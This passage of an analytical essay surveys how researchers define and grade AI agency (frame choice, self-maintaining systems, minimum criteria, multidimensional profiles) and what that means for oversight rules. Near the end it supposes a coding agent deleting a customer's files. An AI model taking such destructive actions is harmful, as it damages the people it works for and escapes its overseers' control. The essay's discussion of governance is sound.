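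Jørgensen and colleagues argue that describing the two parts as one agent is legitimate because this description is a valid abstraction of the more detailed one. It has fewer variables but preserves the causal relationships between them. This gives a rule for connecting two descriptions of the same system, which the comparison with velocity lacked. The rule excludes any simplified model that gets the effects of an intervention wrong.

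A constant utility function, like the zero reward, is a trivial goal because it fits any behaviour. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. A thermostat with a fixed rule fails this requirement if the rule itself must change, so the requirement resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation.

Predictive accuracy rules out many bad descriptions of a system, but it doesn't always leave just one. A complete physical description of a machine would predict its behaviour at least as well as any goal could, so accuracy alone never favours calling the machine an agent. An assessor also has to give some weight to brevity, and that weight can determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent, as with Orseau and colleagues' penalties.

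### Systems that draw their own boundary

Some researchers deny that agency depends on a frame. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a purely "ascriptional" term, one that only reflects how people describe them. There seem to be few published replies to Abel and colleagues on this point. The most direct is a footnote by Kagan and colleagues, who object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not objective.

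Velocity is relative to a frame and still objective, so this objection fails in its general form. It is stronger against Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. If nothing made one frame better than another, a verdict of agency would mostly reflect the assessor's choices rather than the system. But Kagan and colleagues also have to make choices. The class they assign to a language model depends on whether its context counts as part of the operation it performs. They also acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

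Abel and colleagues took their conditions from a paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, but that paper offers a fuller alternative. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an observer can draw a boundary around anything, and could call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace" system. But they argue that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that some systems must mark themselves off from their surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument.

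The argument works against the view that observers create agents by describing them. It works less well against Abel and colleagues, whose claim is about measurement. An assessor has to decide what to measure, but the assessor's agency need not depend on anyone else measuring it.

Barandiaran and colleagues use a living cell as their example of a system that draws its own boundary. Its chemical reactions produce a membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. More generally, they look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. Such a system has its own norms, because some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. It is an agent if it changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help to maintain itself, as a bacterium does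 when it swims toward food.

A system has to meet all their conditions at once. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the source of the action. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but don't serve any of that person's norms. A system can be the source of an action without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird, for example, gets most of its motion from the wind. You can't always identify the source from the movement. Someone who dives off a cliff descends in much the same way as someone who falls, but the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping.

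Abel and colleagues' version of the conditions omits the requirement that the system itself produce its boundary and its norms. Barandiaran and colleagues included this requirement so that no observer would have to supply them. Showing that an observer can draw a cell's boundary in several places therefore doesn't refute their account, because they claim that one of those boundaries is the one the cell maintains.

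The biological account classifies all six test cases as non-agents. A cold room does not endanger the thermostat, and if a coding agent never fixes the failing test, its weights remain on the disk. Barandiaran and colleagues state that systems that only satisfy norms set from outside, such as a fixed function to optimise, should not serve as models of agency. Their account therefore separates bacteria from software but not coding agents from thermostats. But they do not require an agent to be alive. A program that had to earn the money to rent its own computers, and stopped running when it couldn't pay, would come closer to meeting their definition, because its activity would pay for the computers it needs to stay active.

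Even this account does not remove all of the assessor's choices. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that people could apply "almost automatically" to a model whose variables have no labels. They conceded that theirs was incomplete, and that the person building the model often decides what counts as a system changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as ordinary interaction. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still defends an account based on self-maintenance and extends it from protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which presents another biological theory, emphasises that the parts of a system wear out and grow back over different periods. A membrane that looks fixed for a second may be under constant repair over a day. The theory therefore requires researchers to state the scale at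 which they are working, and it rejects the idea that agency is all or nothing.

### Choosing a frame for a particular system

Abel and colleagues' argument matters most in practice when the person choosing the frame has a stake in whether the system counts as an agent. Suppose a company requires human sign-off for every agent, and a supplier wants its coding agent to be exempt. The table shows how each of the four choices could affect whether the coding agent is exempt.

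| Choice | Favours calling it an agent | Favours calling it a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the model and its scaffold | the model alone, which only outputs text |
| Source of action | the model's choice of each command | the user's original request |
| Goal | any goal that helps predict its behaviour | only a goal that it set for itself |
| Adaptation | changes of approach within a run | only changes to the model's weights |

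Every entry in the last column is defensible for some purpose, and the supplier needs only one of them. The company should therefore fix the frame in the rule before anyone applies it to a product. The rule's purpose can guide the choice. If the company is worried about damaged files, the boundary should include the scaffold, because the scaffold runs the commands that change files. A researcher studying whether the language model has goals of its own might reasonably draw the boundary around the model.

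An assessor can also try several frames that suit the purpose. If a payroll program doesn't qualify as an agent in any of them, the choice of frame doesn't matter for that program. If the verdict on a coding agent depends on whether the assessor counts adaptation within a run, the assessor should say so when reporting it.

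## Can minimum requirements or graded profiles replace the line?

After a company has chosen the frame for its rule about agents, it still has to decide what a system needs to count as an agent. Some researchers propose a short list of minimum requirements. Others drop the single dividing line and rate every system on several dimensions, such as how complex its goals are.

### What must every agent have?

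Bent, who argued that the word "agent" had lost its usefulness, tries to restore it with three requirements:

- environmental impact: the system's actions change its surroundings in a meaningful and lasting way that someone can observe or measure;
- goal-directed behaviour: the system pursues an objective, whether its own or someone else's, by planning and carrying out several steps, and it adapts its goals to its environment instead of optimising a fixed target;
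- state awareness: the system keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

In Bent's assessment, a simple chatbot fails all three.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a different minimum. Its theory is mainly about personal assistants that decide when to speak up, but the minimum applies to any agent. An agent must have standing intent (lasting commitments), situated perception (information about its circumstances), significance appraisal (a way of weighing how much a situation matters), constrained selection (a choice among permitted behaviours) and feedback with revision. Having an element in part is enough, but a system that completely lacks even one of the five is not an agent, however capable it is.

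The table applies both minimums to the six test cases. Ferreira published verdicts on a thermostat, a coding agent, and a scheduled rule much like the backup script. The other entries come from applying the two sets of criteria as written.

| System | Lasting effect | Plans and carries out steps | Keeps track of state | Agent for Bent? | Agent for Ferreira? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | barely | no | no |
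| Payroll program | yes | no, its steps are fixed | at most running totals | no | no |
| Backup script | yes | no | yes, what it last copied | no | no |
| Route planner | only through the driver | plans only | yes, a map | no, unless effects through drivers count | possibly |
| Workflow | yes, if it saves its output | no, its author fixed the steps | within a run | no | probably not |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | within a run | yes | yes |

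Both minimum requirements classify the clear cases as most people would, without requiring an agent to be a language model. It is still unclear whether they exclude systems based on something an assessor can measure.

### Does planning exclude the thermostat?

Bent's requirement of environmental impact excludes very little, because a thermostat warms the room and a backup script leaves copies on a disk. State awareness doesn't exclude much either. The script needs a record of what it copied last, and Bent's example of the lowest acceptable level of memory is a smart-home system that maintains temperature settings and remembers recent preferences. The planning requirement therefore has to exclude nearly all ordinary programs.

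An engineer can tell that a thermostat does not plan by reading its program, which contains nothing that generates or compares sequences of actions. But Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, and credits it with "simple multi-step strategies like navigation and recharging". Returning to the charger when the battery runs low is the same kind of rule as switching on the boiler when the room gets cold. Navigating by a stored map is better evidence of planning, although some models may do little more than follow a fixed pattern. A payroll program also carries out several steps, so the requirement needs a way to distinguish planning a sequence of steps from following one. Bent does not provide a way to do this, and says that the field still needs quantitative measures for its thresholds.

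Taken literally, the condition on fixed targets would exclude too many systems. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass has a fixed target, and only its subgoals change. The vacuum cleaner's goal of cleaning the floor is also fixed. Bent must mean that the system adapts its approach, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as adaptation.

The published classifications also depend on more than the three requirements. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they cannot learn, yet the vacuum cleaner qualifies even though it cannot improve with experience. Bent also accepts that a system that recommends products or videos may have enough impact through its users' behaviour. By that reasoning, a route planner that redirects thousands of drivers has an impact too, and it would fail to qualify only because it leaves the driving to them.

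### Does the thermostat weigh what matters?

Ferreira excludes the thermostat because it does not appraise significance. Assessors using the theory score each element as absent, partial or full. For appraisal to count as even partial, the system's evaluation must draw on something it keeps beyond the current input, such as a memory, a lasting goal or a prediction of what an action would cause. The system must also weigh how much the situation matters, not just test a fixed condition. A thermostat keeps a target temperature but only compares the latest reading with that target.

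A coding agent only partly passes. Ferreira explains that before running a risky command, the agent considers the state of the task and the likely consequences, and may then go ahead, run a test first, make a smaller change or ask. An assessor could check this by changing the stakes and observing how the agent responds, for example by telling it that a directory holds the only copy of a customer's records.

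These conditions are more specific than most definitions of agency, and they exclude a plain thermostat, but they do not clearly exclude a slightly better one. Many heating controllers set the boiler's output according to how far the room is below its target and how long it has been there. Such a controller uses a stored record as well as the current reading, and it responds by degree. If the room has been a degree too cold for an hour, the controller heats it harder than if the temperature has only just dropped. Ferreira could reply that this is still a fixed formula and that a shortfall in temperature is not the same as significance. But a language model with fixed weights also applies a fixed formula, though a vastly longer one. To exclude the controller, Ferreira would have to stipulate which quantities count as significance.

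The route planner, Karnofsky's model of a tool, might also count as an agent. It keeps a map, predicts how long each route would take and compares the routes by degree, which looks like appraisal. If it also recalculates when the driver misses a turn, it may have all five elements at least in part, since Ferreira counts communication as behaviour.

Small differences in scoring can change whether a system counts as an agent. Ferreira rates systems on nine elements that all complete agents share, including the five in the minimum. A basic chatbot gets 33% of the available marks and a chat assistant with memory and tools gets 39%. The difference is half a mark out of nine, but that half mark is for appraisal, so only the assistant counts as an agent. The chatbot's conversation history doesn't help it, because Ferreira treats the history as part of the current input. Much of what a coding agent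 knows during a run could be treated the same way, so its half mark for appraisal depends largely on whether it predicts the effects of its actions. Ferreira advises assessors to flag such borderline scores and, where useful, to report the alternative verdict.

### Four dimensions instead of one line

Anyone who finds these borderline verdicts arbitrary may prefer to describe a system's agency along several dimensions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests doing this instead of looking for a canonical definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel developed the most detailed scheme of this kind for AI governance. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. The table summarises the levels for three of these dimensions. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person.

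| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as the principal dictates | no goal | cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | automates a single task | one goal, pursued fairly directly | one specific task, such as a single game |
| 2 | automates a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | one goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | closely related tasks, such as board games |
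| 3 | does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | breaks a complex goal into subgoals | several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | does all tasks without oversight | also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | all human cognitive work |

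Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess a system's efficacy by how much control it has and the kind of environment it acts in. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone takes its advice.

| Control | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
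| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Except in the top row of the matrix, each step up in control raises the level by one, and so does each step closer to the physical world. A weak robot therefore gets the same level as a program with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these values as heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

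They illustrate the scheme with four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo's efficacy is low because it can affect only a game of Go. The Waymo car has the highest efficacy because its actions on the road are physical and often irreversible, but it has less generality than either language model because it can only drive. Developers can change a system's profile by modifying the system. A language model may have a very different profile once it can call functions that act on the world, which fits the view that agency belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

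The scheme still relies partly on a line between agents and other systems. At the lowest level of goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel comment that "an entity that does not pursue a goal is not an agent". They say the same of anything that cannot influence an environment, although their lowest level of efficacy describes an "AI agent" that can only observe. An assessor therefore still has to decide whether a system pursues a goal before giving it a profile, and the levels provide no new way to decide. A thermostat's place on the scale, for example, depends on this decision.

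Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) offers a philosopher's version with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Goal-directedness is itself a matter of degree. Dung leaves out generality, so doing only one thing doesn't make a system less of an agent, and adds the ability to act for reasons. Ranisch and Salloch explain that some philosophers attribute this ability to AI without assuming that it has mental states like ours. One possible test is Kenton and colleagues' question of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Dung hopes profiles will help determine whether agency contributes to a being's moral status and when AI systems might seek power.

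*Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a longer list of eight dimensions. It describes satellite navigation as somewhat goal-directed but with no drive to preserve itself. Karnofsky's tool can therefore be placed on some of the dimensions without being called an agent.

### A profile for the thermostat

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels can be applied to a thermostat and a coding agent, although they did not rate either one themselves. The ratings below are for a coding agent that works unattended, and they follow the published profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

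| Dimension | Thermostat | Coding agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4: works alone in ordinary conditions | 3: works alone except on critical decisions | −1 |
| Efficacy | 3: constrained control of a physical environment | 3: acts partly through people and partly through software | 0 |
| Goal complexity | 1: one goal, pursued directly | 4: many subgoals to order and balance | +3 |
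| Generality | 1: one task | 3: several domains | +2 |

The coding agent's advantage over the thermostat comes entirely from goal complexity and generality. To fix a failing test, the agent may have to trace the mistake through several files, while a thermostat in a cold room can only switch on the boiler. The user can also ask the agent for a letter or a chart, but nobody can give the thermostat another job.

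Some of these levels are debatable. An assessor might give the coding agent a 4 for autonomy, the same as the thermostat, and a current model might deserve a 4 for generality, which would widen the gap there. The thermostat's autonomy rating is the most doubtful. Level 1 describes a system that automates a single task, as a thermostat does, and a rating of 1 would put the coding agent two levels ahead. But the thermostat would then rank low for doing only one thing, which generality already measures. Level 1 also assumes that the principal directly oversees the system's other tasks, and a thermostat has no other tasks.

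The difference would probably fall in a similar place on Dung's dimensions. The thermostat can match or beat the coding agent on goal-directedness, at least as MEG measures it, and it works independently and affects the room directly. It does worse on planning and on acting for reasons, since a miswired thermostat would keep cooling a cold room.

In these profiles, the clear agent and the clear tool differ mainly in how complicated a goal they can handle and how many different things they can do. They hardly differ in autonomy or the pursuit of a goal, the two properties that most definitions rely on. Goal complexity and range of abilities both come in degrees, so the profiles explain why people classify the two systems differently but don't show where between them an agent begins.

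### Would two assessors agree?

The levels depend heavily on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy, although it chooses every move itself, because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2, partly because people have to start its tasks. The Waymo car gets a 4, although it may ask for human help in unusual situations. Each rating is defensible, but another assessor could give different weights to starting a task, doing it and recovering from problems.

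A more mathematical measure would not necessarily help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in a footnote that a system's control could be measured by its empowerment, which is how far its actions can influence what it later senses. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.67 or more counts as comprehensive control. A thermostat has one switch and one sensor, and over an hour or so the switch largely determines what the sensor registers. If the scale is relative to the most that a two-way switch could achieve, the thermostat might score close to 1. It would then get a 5 for efficacy in the matrix, the level that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate with humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure. Empowerment measures a system's influence over what it can sense, which for the thermostat is one number, but not how much that number matters to anyone else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also propose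 measuring goal complexity by how long people take over comparable tasks, as METR's time horizons do.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different people would give the same system the same profile. Bent calls the paper's ratings "purely illustrative". Ferreira lists reliable scoring as an open problem and asks what examples and checklists would help assessors agree, especially on the five elements that decide whether something is an agent. The closest evidence comes from Cihon and colleagues, whose raters had specific code settings to look for but still often disagreed about the range of actions a program could take. Raters might well agree less on broad descriptions such as "high goal complexity".

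In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) nonetheless used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions to explain what they meant by language-model agents, then examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for such agents. Experts validated the procedure for analysing the papers. But the procedure checked whether benchmarks met criteria such as realistic tasks and cost reporting, so its validation does not show that the dimensions give consistent ratings of agents.

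### Adding up the levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up the levels in a profile to get a single score, and there is no good reason to. The numbers only rank the levels within each dimension, so a step from 1 to 2 in generality need not be worth the same as a step from 3 to 4 in autonomy. Adding them would give AlphaGo 7, the thermostat 9, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 13 and the Waymo car 14. The thermostat scores higher than AlphaGo because it acts in a physical environment, but if its autonomy were rated 1 instead of 4, its total would fall to 6, below AlphaGo's.

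Some systems can be ranked without adding their scores into a total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension and higher on three, so it is more agentic under any reasonable way of combining them. The Waymo car and Claude can't be ranked this way, because the car is ahead on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality. The thermostat and the coding agent can't be either, if the thermostat really has more autonomy.

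The dimensions also overlap. Once a system meets the minimum, Bent rates it on environmental interaction, goal complexity, memory over time, learning and autonomy, and devotes a section to how these dimensions affect one another. For instance, a system with a poor memory cannot pursue a long plan. Adding up the ratings would therefore count some abilities twice.

### Rules for single dimensions

Someone who has to write a rule may object that a graded profile only postpones the choice of a cut-off, since a rule either applies to a system or it doesn't.

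Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach different rules to different dimensions. A system with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines the safety measures, from basic controls in a simulation to full impact assessments for robots. Goal complexity affects how people can test a system. People can check a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human ones, but a system that makes long plans and trades one aim against another may need more advanced methods, including ones that examine its internal workings.

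This approach helps the company that requires human sign-off. If it is worried about money leaving its accounts, it can require approval for every payment above a certain amount. The rule covers both the payroll program and the coding agent, so nobody has to decide whether either is an agent. The company still needs a cut-off, but it can base the amount on what it can afford to lose.

Rules based on a single dimension can require the wrong amount of oversight, however. If autonomy alone determined oversight, a thermostat with an autonomy level of 4 would need continuous monitoring. People leave thermostats unwatched because they are predictable and a mistake usually does little harm, so the rule should also consider goal complexity and the harm a system could do. Efficacy levels can understate the risk, since the thermostat and the coding agent both get a 3 although the coding agent may be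 able to wipe a company's disks. The matrix has no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software, because the files are real rather than simulated and no person has to carry out the action. A list of what the program has permission to change would be more useful for deciding oversight than its efficacy level.

### Is agency a quantity at all?

Some social scientists reject the idea of measuring how much agency a system has. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social situations, and is closely tied to whom they hold accountable. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, researchers should study when and why people start treating something as an agent.

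Timaite and Castelle cite a 2024 study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not, which suggests that such attributions vary. In some languages, including Samoan, the grammar of a sentence can show whether the speaker regards someone as an agent, so anthropologists can observe these judgements directly. Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues in particular for writing about "increasingly agentic" systems as though a system had more or less agency regardless of its social setting.

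The objection is convincing against a total score, which has no clear meaning, but weaker against the separate dimensions. Whether a program can make a payment without approval or do more than one kind of task does not depend on how anyone regards it. Someone who accepts everything Timaite and Castelle say about the word "agency" could still record these facts under another name. Attributions of agency may also depend partly on such facts. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people assigned an AI much more of the blame when it had chosen the means itself.

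Accountability depends on what people owe one another as well as on what a machine can do. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to describe their products as agents, because this can shift blame from the company to the software. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files, and its supplier cites a high autonomy rating to argue that the agent acted on its own. Even if the rating is accurate, it does not excuse the supplier, who chose to sell software that works without supervision.
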